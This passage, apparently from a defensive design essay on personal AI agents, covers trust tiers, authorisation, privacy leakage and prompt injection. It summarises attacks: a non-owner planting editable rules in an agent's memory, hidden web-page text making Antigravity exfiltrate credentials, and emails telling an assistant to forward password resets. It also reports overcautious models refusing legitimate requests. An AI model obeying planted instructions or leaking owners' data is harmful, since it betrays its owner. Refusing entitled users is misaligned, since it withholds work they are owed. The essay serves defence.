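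These refusals are weaker evidence than the failures because Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers had also tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

### The objection that OpenClaw is built for one operator

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. They let twenty would-be attackers contact the same agents, which the guidance rules out. In May 2026, OpenClaw described its guidance as meant for one trusted operator per gateway, and by July it had widened this to include a team whose members trust each other. Under the guidance, people who distrust each other need separate gateways and credentials, and ideally separate machines.

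This is a fair defence of the product, because under the defaults that OpenClaw's *Security* described in November 2026, most chat channels would have answered a stranger's direct message with a pairing code and kept the message from the model. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a carefully configured OpenClaw behaves. But OpenClaw also accepts the study's main lesson, since it tells owners to decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act, and to "assume the model can be manipulated".

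It doesn't solve the problem for Nadia either. Even if only she can message her assistant, strangers can still write to the mailbox it reads. She also wants her colleague to be able to ask the assistant when she is free.

### Separate agents or tiers within one agent

If the colleague uses a separately installed agent that has no token for Nadia's mail, no message to that agent can extract her mail, however persuasive. Separate installations are the better choice for people who actively distrust each other.

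However, the colleague's agent can't check when Nadia is free without some access to her calendar. If it queries Nadia's assistant instead, her assistant again receives a request from someone other than its owner and needs a rule for handling it.

Tiers within one agent supply the rule, but the same checks protect all of Nadia's tokens, so one mistake in the code that recognises her could expose them all. OpenClaw's display-name flaws were mistakes of this kind.

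A designer can combine the two. One agent talks to other people and holds a token that gives access only to Nadia's free and busy times. A second agent, which only Nadia can message, handles her mail, files and payments. The first agent cannot reveal her doctor's letter even if someone manipulates its model completely, provided it cannot read the second agent's data. In OpenClaw, an agent that runs without a sandbox can by default read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, so Nadia would need two gateways or stricter settings.

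With the combination, she has to maintain a second installation, and the private agent still reads mail from strangers. I expect a couple who share most things can manage with tiers in one agent, but someone whose clients can message the agent should probably have two agents.

### When the model knows who is speaking

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* often had to guess who was writing. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in simulated workplaces where every message carried its sender's name and the model was given each person's role.

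In one test, users gave instructions that could conflict, and the model had to follow the person with more authority. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asked to continue it. GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions with 94.2% accuracy when the users agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. The accuracy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, fell less, from 94.2% to 91.2%.

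Another test resembles the private tier. The model had to guard a confidential record, such as a salary database, that only certain users could see. Other users tried to access it, sometimes by pretending to have permission or by applying pressure. Yang and colleagues scored the model on privacy (whether it withheld the record from unauthorised users) and utility (whether it served the authorised ones).

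| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it often failed to give people answers they were entitled to. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 by the tenth round, so a model that passes a single check may still disclose private data later in a long conversation. The averages can also hide how often a model leaks something. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a privacy score of 77.8, yet it disclosed something to an unauthorised user in 36.3% of conversations.

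Better information about the users did not reliably help. In the test with conflicting instructions, Yang and colleagues gave four models an authenticated list of everyone's identity and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance.

Having the model talk to each person alone also had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score against the same attacker rose from 78.3 to 89.6, but GPT-5.2's fell from 100 to 68.1. The confidential record was in the model's context either way. OpenClaw's separate sessions offer a different kind of protection, because the model cannot repeat Nadia's messages in a session that never contained them.

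A personal agent has only one owner, so its rule is simpler than those of these workplaces, and its model might do better. But for medical letters, leaks in even a few per cent of conversations are too many. Yang and colleagues recommend authorisation checks outside the model.

### Delivering a message and approving an action

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three powers that are easy to confuse, which are delivering a message, approving an action and carrying it out. In its example of a $100 expense claim, an agent may forward a message saying that a manager has approved the claim, but forwarding it does not give the agent a manager's authority. Another agent may be able to request the payment without authority to approve it.

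In their design, the payment tool checks a proof of approval before it pays. The signatures must cover this particular claim and action, they must be recent, and they must come from a group of people whose joint approval is enough. If 𝒬(x) is the collection of such groups for action x, the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to obtain a valid proof of a false claim is

κ(x) = min |Q|, taken over all groups Q in 𝒬(x).

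This number is 1 if one signature is enough and 2 if any two of three managers must sign. The formula assumes that the signers' credentials are independent. If Nadia requires approval from both her phone and her laptop, but one password unlocks the keys on both, an attacker still needs to steal only that password.

The experiment gave four models approvals with invalid proofs across 48 tasks. Llama 4 Maverick requested the forbidden action in 54.2% of trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool's code rejects every invalid proof, so it carried out none of these requests. Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron 3 Super depended on that check to block the action in more than half of their trials.

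A further experiment labelled some messages as coming from a verified source. With or without the label, Claude never acted on the false claims and Llama acted on 98.3% of them. Nemotron acted on half of the false claims without the label and none with it, but the label also made it much less willing to act on true claims, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

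A valid proof shows that the right people approved something, but they may have been wrong to approve it. If Nadia believes a forged invoice is real and orders her assistant to pay it, every identity check will pass because the command is hers.

### Why text in an email carries no authority

When Nadia asks her assistant to read an email, she authorises it to read. She can't have agreed to any requests in the email, because she doesn't yet know what they are. This applies to friendly messages too. If her partner emails "please book the hotel", the assistant can tell Nadia about the request, which becomes a command when she says yes.

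Owners sometimes delegate, as when Nadia says "follow the instructions in my accountant's email". The authority is hers, but she may not know what she has ordered, so the assistant should list the specific actions and let her approve them. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* includes instructions to read a file and do exactly what it says among its warning signs.

To limit prompt injection, OpenClaw puts markers at the beginning and end of outside text for the model. It also suggests having a separate agent without tools read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. This limits what an attack on the reading agent can do directly, but the summary can repeat a planted instruction, so the main agent should treat the summary as outside text too.

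Models have become better at ignoring such instructions. OpenClaw cites a 2026 competition with 272,000 attacks, which counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an inbox accepts unlimited mail, and if each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenClaw also notes that attackers who adapt to a particular defence have succeeded more than 80% of the time in published tests.

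Outside text becomes harder to recognise once the agent saves it. In *Agents of Chaos*, a non-owner persuaded the agent Ash to help write a set of rules for the Discord server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The non-owner could still edit the linked document and later added new instructions. Ash refused about half the time at first, but eventually complied with every instruction after the non-owner reworded it. It removed people from the server and, without being asked, shared the link with another agent. An agent's memory should therefore record who wrote each item, so that the agent does not later mistake a stranger's text for the owner's instructions.

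### Whose authority a scheduled task uses

When Nadia's assistant prepares her briefing at 7 a.m., nobody has just sent it a message. The task runs on the authority of the person who ordered it, so the scheduler needs to store who that was and what they asked for. OpenClaw calls the authority behind a scheduled run "standing orders". Its scheduler is part of the gateway and, according to OpenClaw, keeps its jobs through a restart.

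Creating a scheduled task changes something outside the conversation, so it belongs in the action tier. Otherwise Nadia's colleague could ask the assistant to send him her calendar every morning, and by the next day the request would look like part of the assistant's own routine. The endless scripts in *Agents of Chaos* also began with a non-owner's request and kept running on the owner's machine.

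A scheduled task should also lose its authority when the owner withdraws the permission behind it. If Nadia cuts off the assistant's access to her mail, a job she created last month should not be able to keep reading it with an old token.

An owner's order to do a task does not authorize the assistant to follow instructions it finds along the way. Suppose Nadia has told the assistant to archive newsletters every morning, and one of them contains an instruction to forward her bank statements. Her order covers archiving that newsletter, but no one has authorized the assistant to forward the statements.

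## Why identity gates commands but not general information

When Nadia's assistant pays a bill or deletes a folder, it uses authority she delegated to it. It has to know who gave the order, because otherwise anyone could use that authority. Telling someone that it can read a calendar doesn't use her authority, provided she has already approved sharing that fact with anyone.

An identity check protects information only by refusing somebody. If everyone may have the answer, a check that works correctly never refuses anyone, so it adds no protection. It also wrongly blocks clients who have no account on the right chat service, and somebody has to maintain its code.

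Nadia's assistant can safely answer a question for anyone only if she has already decided to make the answer open-tier information. Reading her doctor's letter changes nothing, just like reading open-tier information, but she hasn't cleared the letter for other people, so the assistant may give it only to her.

Publishing an item is an action because it changes what every stranger can read, and Nadia can't make strangers forget it afterward. Only she should be able to move an item into the open tier, and the assistant should ask her for slow confirmation first.

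### Rules for reading and rules for changing

Computer security has had separate rules for reading and changing information since the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model for military systems that rank information by secrecy. Users may not read anything above their clearance or write to a lower level, where people with less clearance could read the result. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model ranks information by trustworthiness instead. Users may not change anything ranked above them or rely on anything ranked below them. *SPA* (2026), a security design for AI agents, applies both models. Sensitive data should not flow to anyone unauthorised, and untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs.

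Suppose Nadia's assistant enforced only Bell and LaPadula's rules. Her colleague could not read her invoice template, but he could overwrite it with his own bank details, because writing to a more secret file reveals nothing to him. If the assistant enforced only Biba's rules, he could not change the template, but he could read her doctor's letter, because reading the letter doesn't change it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) combines the two models by labeling data for both secrecy (public or secret) and integrity (trusted or untrusted). A stranger's question about the assistant's tools is untrusted, but the assistant can answer it without knowing who the stranger is, because the list of tools is public and may go to anyone. Identity matters for a payment because an untrusted message may not cause one, and evidence that the message came from Nadia would make it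 trusted.

### Open design

Attackers can also use a published list of tools to choose targets. Saltzer and Schroeder answered this worry with the principle of open design, under which a system's security should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how the system works. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the system's security. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. Secrecy is certainly unrealistic for OpenClaw, whose code anyone can read on GitHub.

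If the colleague learns that Nadia's assistant can pay by card, he still can't get it to make a payment. If he could, the fault would be in the action tier, and hiding the tool list would only make it slower to find.

But the principle doesn't require her to publish everything. A list of exact software versions would help an attacker find assistants that still have OpenClaw's display-name flaws, and hardly anyone else would want it.

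### What belongs in the open tier

| Kind of information | Example | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The assistant can check a calendar, draft mail and make payments | Software versions, and tools whose names say something about Nadia, such as a fertility tracker |
| Record types | An event has a title, a time, a place and guests | The titles, places and guests themselves |
| Policies | Only Nadia can order a payment | The names of people with special permissions |
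| Service status | The calendar connection is down | Error messages, which may quote private data |
| Free and busy times | Nadia is busy on Thursday from two to four | What she is doing, where and with whom |

With this information, the colleague can arrange a meeting without interrupting Nadia. If the assistant refuses someone's request, that person can also find out which rule applied and ask Nadia directly.

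### Google Calendar's sharing roles

Google Calendar has offered a similar arrangement for years. The owner of a calendar can give other people one of these roles.

| Role | What it allows |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Free/busy reader | Seeing when the calendar is busy, without event details |
| Reader | Reading events, except the details of private ones |
| Writer without private access | Reading and editing events that are not private, and seeing private ones as busy blocks |
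| Writer | Reading and editing all events |
| Owner | Everything a writer can do, and changing other people's access |

The owner of a Google calendar can grant a role to a person, a group, an organisation or the public. According to Google's *Acl*, a reference page for programmers, a public role applies to any user, "authenticated or not". A calendar whose free and busy times are public therefore works as an open tier with no identity check. Brown University's *Share a Google Calendar* describes free and busy times as the default view for anyone with whom the owner has not specifically shared the calendar.

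Until July 2026, anyone who could edit a Google calendar could also read its private events. Google then added the role of writer without private access, which lets people edit a calendar without seeing those events. Google's *New calendar sharing permission level and changes to recurring event visibility* (2026) recommends the role for leaders whose delegates manage their calendars. Google Calendar can now control who may read private events, Bell and LaPadula's concern, separately from who may change the calendar, which was Biba's.

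Google's *Choose what others can do with your calendar* explains that the broader permission takes precedence. If a calendar's owner makes event details public and then limits one person to free and busy times, that person can still see the details. So if Nadia has made her event details public, she can't hide them from a colleague by restricting that colleague's access.

Details can also escape through other people's calendars. An invitation puts a copy of the event on the guest's calendar, and the guest's settings determine who sees the copy. Google warns that an event from a private calendar can become fully visible if the guest's calendar is public. Even if Nadia's assistant answers every question correctly, a client's public calendar could still reveal where she will be on Thursday.

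### Structure can reveal contents

How records are arranged can reveal what is in them. A folder called "Divorce" is an obvious example, but researchers have also inferred private facts from records that contain no words.

*Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) studied the phone logs of 823 volunteers. The logs contained the numbers, times and lengths of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, but not their content. The researchers could identify a volunteer's romantic partner from the pattern of calls and texts with about 80% accuracy. One volunteer had been in contact with a cardiology group, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred an irregular heartbeat and later confirmed it, according to *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016). This single case doesn't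 show how often such guesses about health are right.

File names are closer to what Nadia's assistant holds. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (Harkous, Rahman and colleagues, 2016) ran the same topic-finding software on the file names and file contents of 200 Google Drive users. The software extracted up to three general topics, such as finance, from each user's file names, and 78% of these were also among the top five topics in the contents of that user's files. For narrower topics, such as venture capital, 61% were among the top ten. An app allowed to see only file names could therefore learn a good deal about what a user's documents are about.

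Language models can now do this with much messier data. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) had 465 people install an app that sent their calendar events, contacts, location and a few photos to two open-weight models. The models guessed about things such as health, religion and money, and each participant rated five of the guesses. Participants called 48.8% accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. The system chose the five guesses partly because they seemed likely to be right, so a typical guess was probably worse. On the other hand, the models were old, and the researchers allowed them only about three minutes per person.

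The models in that study could read event titles, and one of their guesses came from an event with "Ultrasound" in its title. Free and busy times alone probably reveal less, but still something, though none of these studies measured how much. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a study of what public traces expose, notes that people rarely state their sensitive traits, but that these traits show up in patterns such as a routine across timestamps. If Nadia is busy every Tuesday at three, a colleague can see that she has a weekly commitment. If he also knows that her physiotherapist works on Tuesdays, he can guess that it is a physiotherapy appointment.

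A designer can answer this objection by defining structure narrowly and asking whether an answer would change if Nadia's private data were different. "Events have titles" would stay the same whatever she had planned, so it can go in the open tier. Her folder names and subject lines would change, so they are contents, even though they look like labels. Under this test, the list of senders and subjects that an agent gave a non-owner in *Agents of Chaos* would have been in the private tier. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a formal version of the test, called noninterference, in 1982. A system passes if changing the secret data doesn't change what an outsider sees.

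Free and busy times fail the test because they come directly from Nadia's calendar, but she has chosen to share them. She can limit what they reveal by having the assistant show only working hours for the next two weeks, or offer only three free slots. Either option would hide most of her routine and still let a colleague book a meeting.

### Harmless answers can add up

Akpan describes how two averages can reveal one person's salary. Suppose that a newsroom publishes its average salary just before and just after a reporter resigns. If n people worked there before, and the averages were a and b, the reporter earned

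n · a − (n − 1) · b.

If 20 people earn an average of $60,000 before the reporter leaves, and the remaining 19 earn an average of $59,000 afterward, the reporter's salary was $1,200,000 − $1,121,000 = $79,000. Anyone who has both averages can therefore work out a private salary, even though neither average is private by itself.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this "composition" and finds that controls on individual steps do the least to prevent it. A check applied to one answer at a time will approve each average.

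Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether models could notice composition as it happened. In one scenario, three agents held customers' names, their purchases and their insurance claims. An attacker who questioned all three could work out that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for one. Across 119 scenarios, some with harmless goals, two of the models blocked only 31–39% of the sensitive queries when they just reasoned before answering. When they also considered what the questioner might be trying to find out, they blocked 89–97%, but success on the harmless tasks fell to 53–62%, from 65–76% with lighter defences. Letting the agents pool their histories and any one of them veto an answer gave a better balance, with 86–90% of sensitive queries blocked and 66–70% success on harmless tasks.

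The attacker had a correct plan from the start, so real attackers would often do worse. Even so, I would not want Nadia's privacy to depend on a model's guess about a stranger's intentions, especially when the models that guessed better also refused so many honest questions.

The open tier can avoid most of the problem because it is small enough for Nadia to review as a whole. She can assume that one person will ask for everything in it. She would need to assume this even if the agent checked identities, because her partner and her colleague could each ask for half and share the answers. If the published list stays the same, repeated requests reveal nothing new.

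Someone who checks Nadia's free and busy times every ten minutes can see when she books something. If a slot fills just after she takes a call, the observer may guess what the call was about. Updating the public times once a day would hide the timing of her bookings, but a colleague might then propose a slot she has since filled.

An agent's owner can't control what people already know, and information that is harmless on its own can expose something private when combined with it. *openPDS*, a 2014 proposal for protecting personal metadata, describes how someone extracted the health record of the governor of Massachusetts by combining an anonymous medical database with a list of voters. An owner worried about a particular person, such as a former partner, should probably leave free and busy times out of the open tier.

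### Questions use the owner's money

Saltzer and Schroeder listed three kinds of security violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. An open tier can prevent the first two and still allow denial of use. If a model writes every answer, each question costs Nadia money, and a flood of questions could stop the assistant from working for her. In *Agents of Chaos*, non-owners used up owners' resources without needing any secrets.

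This objection is correct, but it supports limiting how much people ask, not who may ask. A trusted colleague with a faulty script can send as many questions as an attacker. Most of the cost also disappears if ordinary code returns a stored list without running a model.

### Three safeguards

Publishing a prepared list is safer than letting the model look through Nadia's live data and leave out whatever is private. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) show the risk in *InferPriv*. They gave five models the personal records of invented users and asked them to reply to routine messages, such as a request for hotel preferences. Some records pointed to a sensitive fact that the task did not require, such as diabetes. A separate model then read only the reply and tried to guess the fact.

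When the researchers told the models not to overshare, three of the models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases. But a model that tried to guess the fact from the replies still had it among its top three guesses in 16–25% of cases, after the researchers subtracted its success rate on replies written without the sensitive records. For example, a reply might ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without mentioning diabetes.

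Removing the condition's name from the records barely helped. GPT-6.1 Sol's replies gave the fact away on the first guess in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the records could include the name. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies gave the fact away, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. Personal records are also more relevant to booking a hotel than to answering a question about tools. But a filter that removes forbidden words would have let nearly all of these replies through, while a list Nadia approved in advance contains no hints from records she left out.

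A process with no access to private data should answer general questions. If Nadia already has a separate agent for talking to other people, it can do this. Otherwise, a small program can hold the published list and a token for free and busy times. If someone asks about her doctor's letter, the program can't confirm that one exists. The software can send messages from unidentified senders to this program by default. If Nadia writes from a new phone, she then gets only public answers until she logs in, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose her private data.

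The program still needs a careful owner. It will faithfully publish a revealing tool name if Nadia approved the list without reading it.

**Nadia's assistant needs a limit on requests from each sender and a limit on total requests.** The first stops one person from taking all the capacity, and the second is needed because an attacker can open new accounts. Google Calendar's programming interface has two similar limits, according to Google, which cap requests per minute for each project and for each of the project's users. If an answer costs one cent and the program gives at most 200 a day, strangers can cost Nadia no more than $2 a day.

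The limit per sender uses an account ID only to count requests, no matter whose account it is. Nadia's own requests should have a separate allowance, so that strangers who exhaust the public one can't lock her out.

### Nadia's first two requests

Anyone in the group chat may ask the assistant to list its tools, and it replies with the list Nadia approved. Her colleague learns that the assistant can make payments, but this doesn't help him order one. As the owner, Nadia can ask privately for the complete list, which includes the fertility tracker.

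Anyone in the chat may ask when the assistant's owner is free this week. The assistant answers with free and busy times from a limited calendar tool, so a colleague can propose Thursday morning without learning that she has a medical appointment that afternoon. If he asks why she is busy then, the assistant refuses because the reason is private data.

The same two questions need different handling when they arrive by email. The answers are still public, but a reply would send a message from Nadia's account, and sending mail belongs in the action tier. A reply would also confirm to a spammer that somebody reads the address. The assistant should reply only if Nadia tells it to. She could instead publish the tool list and her free times on a web page, where the sender can find them without a reply.

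## Keeping private data for the owner

Nadia's assistant may tell her what her doctor wrote, because the letter is in the private tier and she is the owner. But if she asks in the group chat, her partner and her colleague can read the answer too. A check based only on who asked would allow the answer, even though the assistant would have refused the same request from either of them.

The check therefore has to cover everyone who will receive the answer. If R is the set of people who can read the reply, and A(k) is the set of people allowed to have item k, the assistant may include k only if

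R ⊆ A(k).

In the private tier, A(k) contains only the owner, so the assistant can give private data only in a conversation that nobody else can read. The software should get the list of members from the chat service and count people who may join later if the service shows old messages to new members.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a researcher's own agent, Liv, in group chats with friends. Liv revealed how full its owner's schedule was and mentioned a family call, both without the owner's explicit permission. Friends in several groups tried to get gossip out of it. They couldn't tell whether the owner had asked for a particular reply or Liv had volunteered it. If Nadia's assistant reveals something in the chat, her colleague may assume she chose to tell him.

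### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) gives a more general account of why the recipient matters. Nissenbaum wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where the information is not secret. Under contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its social context, such as medicine, friendship or work. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes these norms with five parameters. The table applies them to the doctor's letter.

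| Parameter | Nadia asks in private | Nadia asks in the group chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Her assistant | Her assistant |
| Recipient | Nadia | Nadia, her partner and her colleague |
| Subject | Nadia | Nadia |
| Information type | Medical | Medical |
| Conditions ("transmission principle") | In confidence | None that the colleague has agreed to |

A rule based only on the letter's sensitivity would treat the two cases alike. Nissenbaum cites two large studies in which people's privacy expectations depended on all five parameters and descriptions that left one out were ambiguous.

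The theory does not equate privacy with secrecy, so it would allow Nadia's doctor to send the letter to a specialist who is treating her. The private tier is cruder because it treats the owner as the only proper recipient. Nissenbaum accepts such simplifications in limited settings, such as a hospital's access control system. The simplification is reasonable for a personal agent because Nadia can still order the agent to send the letter to the specialist, which is a command in the action tier.

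Contextual integrity initially favours established norms, and Nissenbaum concedes that these may simply suit the powerful. Agents also have few established norms. Nissenbaum suggests mapping the five parameters anyway and then weighing people's interests, wider values and the purposes of the context. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding the use of the information as a sixth parameter. This would help with agents, because Nadia may want her assistant to use the letter to answer one question but not to book a restaurant next month.

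The company that runs the model can also receive private data. In interviews reported in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about a disability than to tell a person. Others were less concerned about the assistant's discretion than about the company behind it. If the model runs on a company's servers, the letter goes there too when Nadia asks her question in private, and checking who is in the chat won't prevent this.

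### How often models leak in groups

Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *MuPPET*, tested whether models adjust what they disclose to a group. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 562 workplace group chats from scenarios they prepared by hand. The chats involve 11 teams of 20 invented employees, and in each team one employee has an AI assistant. The assistant's notes mix a sensitive fact about that employee, such as a health condition, with preferences that follow from it, such as a lighter workload. Each chat ends with a colleague asking the assistant an ordinary question about something like scheduling or travel.

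A language model then judged the replies. A reply counted as a leak if it stated or strongly implied the sensitive fact, and as useful if it drew on at least one of the preferences.

In the first experiment, the assistant answered the same question either to one colleague or to the whole group. Both versions included a warning that the recipients should not learn the sensitive fact. Six of the seven models leaked it more often to the group. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 9.9% to 23.5% and GPT-5.5's from 14.2% to 26.7%. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked it in more than 60% of cases either way.

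The second experiment compared models with no defence to models given one of two kinds of added instructions. One was a general instruction to respect privacy, in three strengths. The other, PrivacyChecker, had the model work through the privacy question in explicit steps. The table gives the results for three models.

| Model | No defence: leaks / useful replies | Strictest general instruction | PrivacyChecker |
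|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% / 74.9% | 9.2% / 65.8% | 17.9% / 73.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.0% / 82.0% | 9.3% / 65.8% | 12.9% / 71.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.5% / 81.1% | 51.4% / 77.4% | 31.1% / 74.6% |

The strictest instruction worked best for the two frontier models but made their replies less useful. It did little for the five smaller open-weight models, which still leaked in 51–58% of cases. PrivacyChecker reduced their leaks to 22–40% of cases. Nadia could keep her letter away from a model company by running a small model on her own computer, but that model would be more likely to reveal it to her colleague.

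Ruzzetti and colleagues looked for causes of the leaks by asking the models simpler questions about 200 of the chats, such as who was taking part and whether the fact was suitable for the whole group. The Llama models often lost track of the participants. When the frontier models leaked a fact, they had usually either misidentified what was suitable for the group or answered every simpler question correctly. A model can therefore correctly identify a fact as unsuitable for a group and still reveal it.

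The test may overstate the harm because it counted every disclosure as a leak, including any that a real employee would not have minded. The chats are also artificial, and newer models may do better. But even a 9% leak rate is far too high for medical letters, and Nadia can avoid the risk by keeping the letter out of the group session. If she keeps her private notes out too, the assistant loses the useful preferences in them. If she wants colleagues to know that she takes no meetings before ten, she can put that in the open tier without the reason.

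*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that agents disclosed protected information most often when someone asked them to confirm it. If Nadia's colleague asks whether she is seeing a cardiologist, the assistant should give the same refusal whether he is right or wrong. If it denied wrong guesses and refused to comment on the right one, he could work out the answer.

### The lethal trifecta

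Private data can leave through a tool even with a check on who reads the reply. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

An assistant's permissions may each look safe but expose private data when combined. Suppose Nadia wants her assistant to read her mail, some of which comes from strangers, and to send replies. A stranger can write an email telling the assistant to forward her password reset messages and then delete them. If the model obeys, it uses its permission to read mail to get the messages and its permission to send mail to forward them.

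The stranger's email carries no authority, but the model's tool call looks the same whether the idea came from Nadia or from the email.

Willison had collected dozens of such attacks on real products by June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. They can't do this for users who connect tools from different makers, so Willison advises those users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

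A later case involved Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page. Antigravity's model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then used a second agent with a browser to send them to a malicious site. A designer therefore has to consider what any helper agents can do too.

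Avoiding the trifecta entirely would rule out much of what people want from a personal agent, such as reading and answering email. The trifecta also covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) points out in *New prompt injection papers*. An injected instruction could make the agent delete Nadia's files even if it had no way to send data out.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of damage. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

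- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session, the rule forbids it to work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer can restrict C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. For Nadia, restricting C is the most practical choice because she wants help with mail from strangers and her mailbox is full of private data.

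Willison thinks the rule is the best practical advice available while defences against prompt injection remain unreliable. He cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper that tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12.

An agent with only two properties can still do harm. Suppose an assistant reads strangers' messages and can pay by card but has no access to Nadia's files. An attacker could still use it to spend her money. Under Meta's wording, the assistant has property B if the designer counts the payment account as a "sensitive system", but a designer who thinks only about private data could miss this.

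"Trusted recipients" is also too vague. Nadia trusts her colleague with contracts but not with her doctor's letter, so if the agent used a single list of trusted addresses, an injected instruction could still make it send him the letter. The list has to depend on the type of information, as contextual integrity suggests.

The limit applies to one session, and Meta doesn't say whether saving something to the agent's own memory counts as changing state. If it doesn't, an agent could read a stranger's instruction on Monday, save it, and follow it on Tuesday in a session with access to private data and a sending tool. Neither session would appear to have all three properties unless the software treated the saved note as untrusted.

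Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning blindly and that approvals can be disruptive or ineffective for background tasks. It also says the rule does not protect against ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Separate memory for each conversation

The remaining measures limit what information is available to the model and what it can do with that information. The simplest is to give each conversation its own memory, much like OpenClaw's separate sessions. The group chat's memory then contains only the group's messages and open-tier information.

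*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* points out that memory can leak both ways between private and group chats. A private remark can surface in a group, and something a friend said in a group can later turn up in the owner's private chat or in another group. So the agent should not store the group's messages in a general memory either.

Separate chat histories are not enough to keep data private if the underlying software shares storage between users. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a single-user application that someone installed on a shared server. Two users had separate sessions, but both sessions used one cache that did not distinguish between them. The designer has to separate each user's caches, search indexes and saved summaries as well as the visible messages.

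### Fetching only what a task needs

Even in a private conversation, the assistant rarely needs all of the owner's private data. To find out when Nadia's next appointment is, it needs the date and time from a letter, but not the diagnosis in it.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called AgentSandbox. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent, which starts with no personal information. A component called the data minimiser selects the details the temporary agent may have. Other components check its messages to and from outside services and filter its result before the persistent agent receives it. The system then shuts the temporary agent down.

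Suppose a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised hotel service requests the user's Social Security number. The temporary agent never received the number, so it can't disclose it. If the service plants an instruction in its response, that instruction should disappear with the temporary agent, provided the filter keeps it out of the result.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. The attack was a planted message instructing the agent to do something malicious before its real task. Averaged over the four areas, the attack succeeded 44% of the time without a defence and 4.3% with AgentSandbox. When there was no attack, the agent completed on average 83.8% of tasks without AgentSandbox and 82.0% with it. The drop was larger in office work, from 77.5% to 70.0%.

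These results are for the whole design, so they do not show how much the minimiser contributed. The tests also used a fixed kind of planted message, and attackers who adapt to a defence do much better. The minimiser's rules are prompts that the system revises based on results, so it can misjudge what a task needs. For a few common requests, a designer could instead list the fields by hand, so that a tool for checking the next appointment returns only its time and never the diagnosis.

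### Closing the ways out

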